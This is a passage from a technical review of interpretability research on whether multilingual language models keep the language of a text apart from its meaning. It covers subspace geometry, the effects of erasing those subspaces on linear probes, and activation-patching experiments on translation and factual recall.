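In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), Marinov, Sharma and colleagues applied the causal inner product to eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Four of the languages were Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations. They added three non-linguistic concepts, one of them male-to-female.

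Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues note that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they focus on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. For example, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. Contrasts involving German overlapped with capitalisation, as in Llama 2.

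What would a right angle between two such contrasts mean? Write F, E, S and G for the vectors of French, English, Spanish and German. Then

⟨F − E, S − G⟩ = ⟨F, S⟩ − ⟨F, G⟩ − ⟨E, S⟩ + ⟨E, G⟩

This is zero whenever all four similarities are equal, whether they are all 0 or all 0.9. So near-orthogonality here means that the languages are about equally far apart, not that they have nothing in common. If French is closer to Spanish and English to German, the result is positive, an exception one would expect from language families. For contrasts that share a language, equal spacing gives a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, not 0.

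The 28 contrasts also provide far fewer than 28 separate pieces of evidence, because eight language vectors have at most seven independent differences. Estimating each contrast from its own word list does add some variation.

Marinov and colleagues also found that languages from the same family form the corners of a simplex. Without a shuffled control, this result adds little evidence, because nonsense categories also form simplices.

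Only the three non-linguistic concepts are relevant to whether language is separate from meaning. French and Spanish passages overlapped almost completely along the male-to-female direction, as they should if gender and language are separate. But that is one concept, and the study did not examine style. Adding the language directions to the residual stream changed the log-odds of individual words as expected, yet gave only limited control over the text the models wrote. All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results may not carry over to Chinese or Arabic.

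### Does whitening help to carry concepts across languages?

If the causal inner product captures something about meaning that languages share, whitening should make it easier to match a concept's direction in one language with its direction in another. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested this on 17 models and four language pairs.

The usual method finds the rotation that best aligns one language's vectors with the other's, then applies it to the concept's direction. The whitened version first whitens each language's vectors using the output vectors of that language's own tokens, then finds the rotation, and finally undoes the whitening on the target side. Each method's score is the cosine between the direction it produces and the concept's actual direction in the second language.

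The most useful part of Acharya and colleagues' study is its control. A covariance matrix consists of a set of perpendicular directions and the variance along each. For the control, they built fake matrices with the real variances but random directions. If the real directions matter, the fake matrices should do worse.

| Method | Share of comparisons in which it beat plain rotation | Average gain in cosine |
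|---|---|---|
| Whitening with the real matrix | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Whitening with fake matrices | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two is well within chance (p = 0.95), and neither did noticeably better than plain rotation, so whitening didn't help in this test. This counts against treating the whitened space as a geometry of meaning that languages share. It doesn't refute the theory of Park and colleagues, which describes how concepts relate within a model's output vocabulary and doesn't cover transport.

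A second finding suggests why the formula may not suit vectors taken from the stream. Concept directions computed from output vectors lay disproportionately along the directions in which the vocabulary varies most, while those computed from the final layer's activations for the same kinds of concept tended towards directions in which it varies little. Dividing by the vocabulary's variance therefore affects the two kinds of vector very differently.

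### Chance levels for whole subspaces

Claims about language or style often involve a subspace with many dimensions. A common measure is the share of a vector's squared length that lies inside the subspace. For a random subspace of rank r in d dimensions, the argument behind the 1/√d rule applies to r coordinates instead of one, so the expected share is

r/d

A random subspace of rank 100 in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B captures about 2.8% of any vector's squared length, give or take 0.4 percentage points. A language subspace of that rank that captures 3% of a meaning vector's squared length therefore captures about as much as a random one would. The cosine between the vector and its projection is the square root of that share, here 0.17. Someone who expects a cosine near 1/√3,584, or 0.017, could easily mistake this for a real connection.

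Comparing two subspaces takes more than one number. The first *principal angle* is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on until one subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, one computes the angles from two matrices, U and V, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first and second subspaces respectively. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

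Two subspaces are orthogonal when all the principal angles between them are 90 degrees. A floor and a wall are perpendicular in the everyday sense, but they aren't orthogonal as subspaces, because they meet in a line and so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

The average squared cosine between two random subspaces of rank 100 in 3,584 dimensions is again 2.8%. But the first principal angle is the smallest of a hundred, and for large random subspaces it is about 71 degrees, a cosine of 0.33. A first principal angle of 75 degrees would therefore mean less overlap than chance.

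An average can also understate overlap. If two subspaces of rank 100 share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal, their average squared cosine is 1%, well below chance. Yet the shared direction could carry all the information that a steering vector disturbs. A report should give the individual angles, or at least the smallest one, along with the average.

### Why random subspaces are too easy to beat

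The r/d rule treats all directions alike, but a model's vectors have much larger components along some directions than others. Of the cases Acharya and colleagues measured, the output vocabulary of a Qwen 2.5 model has the most even spread of variance, and even there the top tenth of directions holds 27% of it. A subspace made up of these directions would capture 27% of the squared length of typical centred vocabulary vectors even if it had nothing to do with language, while a random subspace of the same rank would capture 10%.

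Many methods for finding a language subspace favour directions with high variance. If such a subspace captures 25% of the variation between languages, that is far more than the random baseline but no more than the model's own high-variance directions capture. A stricter test therefore compares the language subspace with the top r principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of the same layer's activations.

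Low overlap needs a similar check. A subspace in which the activations barely vary will capture little of any meaning vector, because it captures little of the activations' variation in general. To show that the language subspace has low overlap with meaning in particular, one should compare it with subspaces of the same rank and variance.

### Controls for a claim of orthogonality

Noise can also make strongly overlapping directions look almost perpendicular. Suppose two estimates of a language direction, made from separate sets of texts, have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other, and the same is true of a style direction. Each estimate then has a cosine of about 0.5 with its true direction. If the true language and style directions have a cosine of 0.8, their estimates will have a cosine of about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

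A claim that two kinds of information are orthogonal should come with these controls:

1. Say which inner product you used and why, and give the result for the ordinary one too.
2. Give the chance level for the actual rank and width, including the smallest principal angle.
3. Shuffle the labels or vectors and repeat the whole procedure, including any whitening. Check that overlapping word lists don't produce the result.
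4. Estimate each direction twice from separate texts and report how well the two estimates agree.
5. Compare with the model's own high-variance directions and with random subspaces that hold the same variance.
6. Include a pair of concepts that should overlap, to show that the method can detect overlap.
7. Change one kind of information and measure the other in the model's output.

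## Is the language of a text stored apart from its meaning?

A trained model's representations of a sentence and its translation differ partly by an offset that depends mainly on the language, and removing much of this offset can leave the meaning intact. But nobody has found a small subspace that contains all the information about the input language, and the offset changes somewhat with the kind of text.

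The idea of such an offset predates today's chat models. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they computed the average vector and the directions in which vectors vary most around it, which together define that language's subspace. Projecting vectors for text in one language onto another language's subspace made the predictions much worse, but in the middle layers most of the damage disappeared when they first moved the subspace to the average of the text's own language. Languages therefore vary along similar directions around different averages. Moving vectors from one language's average and subspace to another's raised the share of predicted tokens in the second language's vocabulary from 10% to 47%.

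Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, used the averages to define a small language subspace. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the unembedding to middle layers of models trained mostly on English and found that the resulting words tended to be English even when the input was in another language. Some researchers concluded that such models translate into English internally. Others think the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words.

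### Estimating a language subspace

Take n texts, each in L languages, and let h(i, ℓ) be the stream vector for text i in language ℓ, usually at the last token of the prompt. The first method averages over texts:

m(ℓ) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(i, ℓ)

It then subtracts what the L averages have in common and applies singular value decomposition to the remainder. The r strongest directions form the language subspace. Since L points span at most L − 1 dimensions around their centre, eleven languages give at most ten directions.

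The second method compares each text with its own translations:

r(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) − (1/L) Σₖ h(i, k)

These differences are called paired residuals. The language subspace consists of the directions in which they vary most, and it can have more than L − 1 dimensions.

Suppose text A has the vector (0, 0) in English and (2, 1) in French, and text B has (0, 5) in English and (2, 4) in French. The average is (0, 2.5) for English and (2, 2.5) for French, so the first method finds only the horizontal direction. The translation differences are (2, 1) for A and (2, −1) for B, and their vertical parts cancel in the average. The horizontal direction captures 4/5 of each difference's squared length. The second method also ranks the horizontal direction first, but at rank two it would include the vertical direction, which distinguishes A from B.

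Both methods work best with translations of the same texts, which keep the topic from varying with the language. Translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens, so some confounds remain. A subspace estimated at the last token may also partly represent the target language.

To remove the subspace, one computes

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. With λ = 1 the whole projection disappears, and with λ = 0.3 the edit removes 30% of it. A negative λ makes the language component stronger.

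### Less language in the middle layers

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Less Language is More* whether information about language interferes with reasoning. They estimated a subspace for this information from averages in eleven languages. They then suppressed it in the middle layers and reinforced it in the higher layers so that the model could still answer in the right language.

They tested ten open models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems with professional translations. Averaged over the eleven languages, accuracy rose in every model, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Language fidelity, the share of answers in the language of the question, stayed about the same or rose. Accuracy often rose more on commonsense questions, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 68.1% to 74.0%. On MGSM, the edit raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 55.8% to 59.0%, compared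 with 60.3% after reinforcement learning.

Stronger suppression raised accuracy further, but it also made the models answer in English more often. Suppression in the top layers sharply reduced fidelity. In Zhao and colleagues' plots, the edit moved the vectors for other languages towards the English ones, which hardly changed.

If language and reasoning were causally independent in these models, the edit would have left accuracy unchanged. A gain suggests that the language component normally interferes with reasoning, and that an edit can reduce this interference. Another possible and simpler explanation is that the edited model drifts into English, in which it is better at maths.

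### How much do the subspaces capture?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested geometry, containment and behaviour separately in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. They estimated subspaces by both methods from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. For the paired method, they scaled all residuals to the same length so that a few large ones could not dominate.

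Their first measure is the share of a translation difference's squared length that lies inside the subspace, averaged over problems and all 55 language pairs. At rank ten, this share fell towards the middle of each model and rose near the output. At its lowest point, 51–67% of the way through the layers, the share on MGSM was 24.0–44.8% for the subspace from averages and 29.6–46.2% for the paired one.

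These shares are far above those of random subspaces, but the model's own high-variance directions are a stricter baseline. In two of the four models, the top ten of these directions, found without language labels, captured a larger share than the subspace from averages did. The paired subspace captured more than those ten directions in all four models. In Qwen2.5, the paired subspace's share on problems that Punglia and colleagues had held out rose from 47.9% at rank ten to 74.0% at rank 100.

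A simple decomposition shows what the missing part means:

h(i, ℓ) = μ + c(i) + g(ℓ) + q(i, ℓ)

Here μ is the overall average, c the contribution of the problem, g that of the language, and q whatever depends on the particular combination of the two. If meaning and language added up, q would be zero. The difference between the French and English versions of any problem would then be g(French) − g(English), and ten directions would capture all such differences between languages. Even on held-out MATH problems, the ten directions computed from averages missed 41–59% of the differences at the layers where they captured least, so q is substantial there. Some of it may come from wording or translation errors, but a single offset per language is at best a rough description of those layers.

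### Probes after removal

In the second test, Punglia and colleagues removed each subspace and checked whether a linear probe could still tell the eleven languages apart on MGSM. They trained a *frozen* probe on the original vectors and tested it on the edited ones, and they trained and tested a *retrained* probe on edited vectors. They kept all translations of a problem on the same side of the train-test split, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising problems.

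| Model | Frozen probe, language averages removed | Frozen probe, top activation directions removed | Retrained probe, language averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

The table gives accuracy after full removal at rank ten in one middle layer of each model. Chance is about 9%. The retrained probes' accuracy never fell below 99.7% at any layer, rank or strength tested, even after the removal of a 100-dimensional paired subspace.

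Three of the four frozen probes collapsed, but this shows only that they had relied on the directions that the edit removed, not that the edit erased the language information. Removing the top activation directions did about as much damage, so the collapse isn't specific to language. Partial removal is an especially weak test of containment, because when λ is 0.5, the language component remains at half its size and a new probe can read it with doubled weights.

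### What the erasure theorem guarantees

These results seem at first to conflict with the theorem behind *LEACE*, that linear probes are useless when all classes have the same average vector. The proof starts from the scores b + Wx that a linear probe gives a vector x. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score of the class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, the probe's loss is therefore at least that of a constant guess, which gives every text the same scores.

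The converse also holds. If one language's average vector differed from the rest, adding a small linear term along that difference to the best constant probe would reduce the cross-entropy.

An edit of the form Px + b prevents linear probes from recovering the language exactly when P removes every direction in which x covaries with the language labels. For eleven languages, there are at most ten independent directions of this kind. *LEACE* finds the edit of this form that changes the vectors least on average. It whitens the vectors, projects out the covarying directions and undoes the whitening. In the original coordinates, the result is usually not a perpendicular projection.

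The guarantee has limits even on the data used for fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still help rank texts by language when the two languages have equal averages. Suppose the score is always 0 for English, while for French it is 1 in nine texts out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Both averages are 0, but a random French text outscores a random English one 90% of the time. This can't explain the perfect retrained probes, because a linear classifier that labels every text correctly also labels the class averages correctly, which is impossible if the averages are equal.

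### Why could the probes still succeed?

The edit probably made the language averages equal on MATH but not on MGSM. The rank-ten subspace from averages spans all the differences between the eleven language averages on MATH, so removing it completely makes those averages equal. By the theorem, a linear probe trained on the same MATH vectors could then do no better than a constant guess. But Punglia and colleagues trained and tested their probes on MGSM, which has easier problems and professional translations. The perfect scores imply that the language averages there still differed after the edit.

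Even a small difference is enough. Suppose that French is offset from English by (1, 0) on MATH and by (1, 0.3) on MGSM. Removing the horizontal direction makes the MATH averages equal but leaves a gap of 0.3 on MGSM. If the vectors within each language vary vertically with a standard deviation of 0.05, a probe with its threshold halfway between the two MGSM averages, three standard deviations from each, identifies the language about 99.9% of the time. Removing a subspace that captures 92% (1/1.09) of the squared offset between two languages can therefore leave the language almost perfectly readable.

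The share of translation differences that the subspace captures is consistent with this explanation. For Qwen2.5, the subspace from averages captured 43.1% of them on held-out MATH problems but only 29.7% on MGSM. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a subspace fitted on half as many problems. A direct test would fit the subspace on one half of MATH and train and test new probes on the other half. If those probes did little better than chance, the change of corpus would be the main cause. If they still identified the language, even small errors in the estimated averages would be enough to leave it readable.

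The theorem doesn't cover the paired subspaces, so they need no such explanation. They consist of the directions with the most variation, and a small but reliable difference between two languages can lie outside even the top hundred of these directions.

The experiment shows that a subspace fitted on one corpus doesn't contain the language information in another, even when both consist of maths problems, but it doesn't show that language information needs more than ten directions on a given set of texts. The result still counts against the simplest hypothesis, which requires the language part to stay the same whatever the text is about.

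### Right answers in the wrong language

For the third test, Punglia and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B while it processed MGSM problems, then had it answer. They tried 37 settings, varying the method of estimating the subspace, its rank, the type of removal and the size of the edit. The standard schedule, following Zhao and colleagues, suppressed the language component in layers 10–19 and reinforced it in layers 20–27. The new measure was joint accuracy, the share of answers that are both correct and in the language of the problem.

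| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Averages, rank 10, half dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Averages, rank 1, full dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit in the second row had the highest accuracy, but almost one in five of its answers was in the wrong language, and joint accuracy fell by 8.80 points. Only three of the 37 settings improved joint accuracy. The best of them removed a single direction and gained 1.60 points. Punglia and colleagues chose that setting using the same problems they evaluated it on, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

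Answers in English may also have had an advantage because they were more likely to finish within the token limit. The experiment stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which cut off 78.8% of the unmodified model's answers in Telugu and 36.8% of those in Bengali. English usually takes fewer tokens.

None of this refutes the gains of Zhao and colleagues, who reported higher fidelity for the same model under a different protocol. They tuned the strength of the edit for each language, whereas Punglia and colleagues used fixed procedures for all languages. Punglia and colleagues report that the public code chooses the setting that best combines accuracy and fidelity, though it is unclear whether this version produced the published numbers. With 250 problems per language, each problem is worth 0.4 points. If the tuning and the final evaluation used the same problems, part of a gain of one or two points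 could be luck.

Punglia and colleagues also obtained similar accuracy gains without editing activations. They kept the problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue in English. Across nine languages, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.78 points and its fidelity fell by 64.71, while GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by 6.53 points and its fidelity fell by 76.76. Telling GLM-Z1 to answer in the original language restored most of the lost joint accuracy, which was slightly higher than with the original prompt in one run and slightly lower in another.

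Translating the problem into English as well raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 27.02 points. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the input language affects how the model uses a meaning. Most answers had already switched language with the English examples alone, so the large additional gain must come mainly from having the problem in English. But the model is weak in some of the nine languages, such as Swahili and Telugu, and may never have formed the right meaning in those cases.

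### Do clusters show that language dominates?

Martins and Dunn, in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, argue that middle layers are not independent of language. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged each sentence's token vectors, computed a centre for each language and checked which centre each sentence was closest to. In layers 1, 8 and 16 (the first, middle and last), 98–99% of sentences were closest to their own language's centre. The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, and TED talks gave similar results.

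Martins and Dunn reason correctly that if a layer were independent of language, a sentence would be equally far from all three language centres. But their conclusion that language remains the major factor organising the space doesn't follow, because the same clusters would appear if meaning and language were perfectly separate.

Suppose every sentence vector is m + l, where m depends only on meaning and l only on language. The centre of a language is then m̄ + l, with m̄ the average meaning. The squared distance from a sentence to another language's centre, m̄ + l′, is

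‖m − m̄‖² + ‖l − l′‖² + 2⟨m − m̄, l − l′⟩

A sentence's squared distance to its own centre is just the first term. If meaning and language are at right angles, the last term is zero and the other centre is always further away, however small the language part is. With a meaning part of length 10 and a language difference of length 1, the distances are 10 and about 10.05, so every sentence is still closest to its own centre. Martins and Dunn used cosine distance, for which the same holds if the language parts are equally long. The 98–99% therefore shows that language is present in every layer, but not that the language part is larger than the meaning part. Martins and Dunn say that their results don't rule out shared concepts in the middle layers.

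Their classifier for 200 languages supports the same limited conclusion. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer.

Another of their experiments is more informative about separation. They collected strings that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and put a sentence in one language before each string. They averaged only over the tokens of the original string. In layer 8, 99% of the strings were closest to the Spanish centre after a Spanish sentence, and all were closest to the French centre after a French one. In the published examples, the Spanish and French opening sentences both mean "There's no way out." The same words with the same meaning can therefore carry a different language component depending on the context. It is unclear whether that component represents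 the language just read or the one the model expects next.

High similarity between translations can mislead as easily as clusters can. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) found cosine similarities close to 0.9 between English sentences and their translations in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, even for Guarani and Jinghpaw, which both models translate very badly. A large component common to all texts could produce this high similarity. If the vectors for two unrelated sentences share a component of length 3, and each adds a component of length 1 at right angles to the shared one and to the other's, their cosine similarity is 0.9.

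### Does the meaning survive?

A better test compares a sentence with both its translation and an unrelated sentence in the same language. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama 2 7B, using the vector at the end of a prompt that asks for the sentence's meaning in one word. In 36.2% of cases, the sentence's vector was more similar to the unrelated sentence's than to the translation's. On average, the translation was 86% as far away as the unrelated sentence, so changing the language moved the vector nearly as far as changing the meaning.

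They then estimated a subspace from paired residuals in 15 languages and removed its 14 dimensions from the last token's vector, at every layer from the seventeenth on. If this subspace held much of the meaning, the edited vectors should do worse on tasks that depend on meaning. They did better:

| Test of Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 208 tests within single languages | 43.8 | 51.1 |
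| Finding translations, FLORES | 25.4 | 49.4 |
| Finding translations, Tatoeba | 13.0 | 47.9 |
| Finding translations, BUCC | 44.3 | 97.1 |

The single-language tests include search, classification and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Scores also rose on average in two other models and for languages that Lin and colleagues hadn't used to estimate the subspace. Removing a random subspace of the same rank didn't help. After the estimated subspace was removed, unrelated sentences in the same language were more similar than translations in only 10.1% of cases. The edit had moved unrelated sentences much further apart but hadn't brought translations closer together.

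The gains are strong evidence that the removed subspace held little of the meaning these tests require, but weaker evidence that it held language specifically. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the translations, so that each group combined unrelated sentences in the 15 languages, they still got 71% of the gain on English tests and 79% on FLORES. Residuals from shuffled groups vary with meaning nearly as much as the original vectors do, so this control comes close to removing the model's top activation directions without regard to language. Correct pairing helps, but much of the benefit comes from directions that can be found without it. This matches what Punglia and colleagues saw with their frozen probes.

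The edited vectors also still clustered by language to some extent, and Lin and colleagues didn't train new probes on them. Removing more dimensions is unlikely to erase the remaining language information without harming performance. Lin and colleagues' scores on English tests were best when they removed around 14 dimensions and declined slowly as they removed up to 128, perhaps because the additional directions carried meaning. In the models Punglia and colleagues studied, the language was still almost perfectly readable after they removed 100 dimensions. The models and tasks differ, but together these results suggest that subspaces found this way begin to include meaning well before they contain all of the language information.

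## Can the target language be changed without changing what is said?

Experimenters can switch the language of a model's answer and keep most of its content if they intervene at a suitable layer and not too strongly. The clearest evidence comes from single-word translation, where a model determines the target language and the concept at different points in its computation, so either can be changed without the other. This shows that language and meaning are causally independent in this task, but not that they lie in orthogonal subspaces.

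### A lemon in Italian

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations and a sixth word to translate. An English-to-French prompt might pair "computer" with "ordinateur", give four more pairs, and end with "cloud" and an opening quotation mark. The model should continue with "nu", the first token of "nuage". Because many words have several good translations, such as "magasin" and "boutique" for "shop", the researchers looked up all the translations in a multilingual dictionary and added up the probabilities of their first tokens.

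The main experiment used 200 pairs of prompts that differed in both languages and concept. In one pair, the first prompt was for translating BOOK from German into Italian and the second for translating LEMON from French into Chinese. At a single layer, the researchers copied the stream vector at the first prompt's last token, the opening quotation mark, over the vector at the same place in the second prompt, then let the second run continue. They repeated this at each of the 32 layers.

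| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | the Chinese word for lemon | nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone", lemon in Italian | language |
| 17–31 | "libro", book in Italian | language and concept |

Up to layer 11, the quotation mark's vector apparently encodes only that a translated word comes next. Dumas and colleagues tested this by patching in the vector from a prompt that mixed random words and languages and so had no right answer. Doing so up to layer 11 did not make the translation worse.

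From layer 12, the vector also specifies the target language, so the patch replaces Chinese with Italian. The concept is still stored at an earlier token, the French word for lemon, which the patch does not change. Later layers retrieve the concept from that token through attention, and the model outputs "limone". After about layer 16, the vector at the quotation mark also contains the concept, so the patch transfers BOOK as well as Italian.

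This experiment never produced the Chinese word for book. Dumas and colleagues got that word by patching the last token of the word to be translated, instead of the quotation mark, at one layer and all later ones. This worked from any starting layer up to 15. The concept and the target language can therefore each change without changing the other.

### Shared concepts or pairs of languages?

These results fit two hypotheses. Under the first, the model represents the concept independently of any language, infers the target language from the examples, and combines the two in its last layers. Under the second, every concept is tied to a language, so the model represents "German BOOK", for example, and has a separate way of turning German concepts into Italian ones. For ten languages, the first hypothesis requires ten ways of putting concepts into words, while the second requires 90 ways of converting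 concepts, one for each ordered pair of languages.

Dumas and colleagues distinguished between them by averaging. They took five prompts with the same concept but different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and different target languages, and patched the average of their concept vectors into the prompt from French to Chinese. If each vector is a concept part z plus a language part, the average is

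z + (average of the five language parts)

and the concept survives intact. If concepts are tied to languages, the average is a blend of five different things, and the model should struggle to translate it.

The model translated better from the averaged vector than from a single prompt's vector. Averaging over five prompts with the same two languages but different example words did not improve translation, so the benefit came from combining languages. The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B could also define the concept from an averaged vector about as well as when given the word itself.

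This result rules out the strong form of the second hypothesis, in which the languages share nothing that the model can use. It is weaker evidence against a mixture of the two hypotheses. In the previous section's formula, h = μ + c + g + q, the term q is the part that depends on the particular combination of content and language. Averaging over five languages leaves c unchanged and, if the q terms are independent, cuts the variance of their average to a fifth. A concept vector that is partly specific to its language would therefore also become easier to read. The improvement suggests that averaging removed something, though that may have been only noise.

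The concepts were also easy, drawn from 200 picturable words of basic English. Dumas and colleagues say they didn't study words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Separate in time, not by angle

At layer 14, the quotation mark's vector contains the target language but not yet the concept. It can be written as p + l, where l is the language and p is everything else. The patch replaces it with p′ + l′, and later layers add the concept m. This works regardless of the angle between l′ and m. At layer 20, the vector is p + l + m, and the patch replaces all three parts, again regardless of the angle.

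Patching a whole vector can't show how the parts within it are arranged. Dumas and colleagues mention a split into orthogonal subspaces only as an example of what would make independent changes possible. To test for this split, one would have to find a candidate language subspace at layer 20, copy only the part of the vector that lies in it, and check that the concept is still LEMON. Random subspaces and the model's high-variance directions would serve as controls.

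The language-only effect was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 than in Llama 2 7B. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that these models compute language and concept in overlapping layers. If a model does so, the independence of language and concept must depend more on their having separate directions in the residual stream.

### A different order for facts?

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used similar patches on factual questions. They tested two multilingual models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), by copying the last token's vector from an English prompt into a prompt in another language.

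One experiment patched the vector from the English prompt "France's capital is" into a Spanish sentence about the official language of France. When the patch was applied in the middle layers, the models often answered "París", so it had changed the relation (which fact to look up) but not the language of the answer. Another experiment patched the vector from the same prompt into a Spanish sentence about the capital of Germany. Just before the layers that retrieve the answer, this patch often produced the English name "Berlin", so by then the vector carried the target language but not yet the answer. The relation therefore reaches the last token first, followed by the language and then the answer.

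Both teams describe this as the opposite of the order in translation, where language came first, but the two findings conflict less than that suggests. In both tasks, the target language arrives before the content of the answer. In factual recall, the relation arrives even earlier. Dumas and colleagues' patches could not have revealed when the corresponding information arrived in translation, because both of their prompts asked for a translation.

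These stages are not distinct in every architecture. In mT5, which reads its input with a separate network, information about the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, and Fierro and colleagues saw very few mixed answers such as "París".

The word in the target language seems to appear late. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the unembedding to the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B while the model recalled facts in various languages. In the 21.3% of cases where the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise in the rankings around layer 10, and the word in the target language ranked first only in the final stages.

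### From words to sentences

Translating a sentence takes many tokens, so the model has to keep to the target language for longer. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for sentence translation. They put five example translations in each prompt and corrupted them in two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so the target language was unclear. In the other, they were in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences. The researchers then patched each head's average output from intact prompts into the corrupted ones and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered.

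Fewer than 1% of the heads made a marked difference, and the heads that mattered were mostly different for the two kinds of damage. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.13. The sets therefore share about 23% of their members, compared with the 5% expected for two random sets of that size.

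Next, the experimenters gave the model a sentence with no instruction or examples, and added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group to the residual stream. The model translated about as well as when it was told what to do. It did much worse with outputs from only one of the two groups. A meaning vector from one pair of languages also worked with a language vector from another pair, except when the target language was Wolof, which the model handles poorly.

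When translating out of English, a model with 1% of its language heads removed switched between several languages within a sentence. With the heads for meaning removed, it often repeated the original sentence or translated it badly. When translating into English, it stayed in English whichever heads were removed.

These vectors separate the target language from the instruction "write something equivalent". They don't contain the meaning of any particular sentence, since they are averages over many sentences. So Lasnier and colleagues extend the result on target language from words to sentences, but don't isolate the content being translated.

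### Three swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed individual features instead of whole vectors. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They split the task into an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and swapped each in turn:

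- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Replacing the features that detect the language of the text changed the language of the answer but not the operation or the operand.

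The new operation and operand features came from English prompts and still worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the model uses them in all three languages. As further evidence, 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit were active on all three prompts, though only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

The swaps also show that the angles between feature directions are a poor guide to what the features do. Synonym and antonym features call for opposite operations, yet their reading directions all had positive inner products with one another, and their writing directions were at most slightly opposed.

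Two things limit the result. First, the answer changed only once the synonym features reached about four times their normal strength, and the experimenters set them to six times normal. An edit that large may work partly by overwhelming the rest of the computation. Second, the operand is represented on the word "small" in early layers, the language on the last token in early layers, and the operation on the last token in middle layers. As in Llama 2, some of their independence comes from this difference in token position and layer.

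The features for "say something large" had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese words, and answers in French and Chinese depended more on features specific to those languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output, which matches how Gemma behaved without its language heads.

They also measured how many features are active on both a text and its translation, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, later found that this overlap rises with the length of the text, possibly because longer texts give more features a chance to become weakly active by accident. The overlap figures are therefore weaker evidence than the swaps.

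### The language read and the language to write

Swapping the features that detect French text changed the language in which Haiku answered. That prompt called for an answer in its own language, so it made sense for the model to base the target language on the input language. But the two need not share a direction. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found a signal for French output that probes trained on French text did not detect in many of the layers it passed through.

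One could train a probe for the target language on prompts like those of Dumas and colleagues. "French to Chinese" and "French to Italian" prompts have the same input language, so a probe that distinguishes them at the last token must be using information about the target language.

### Four hundred coordinates

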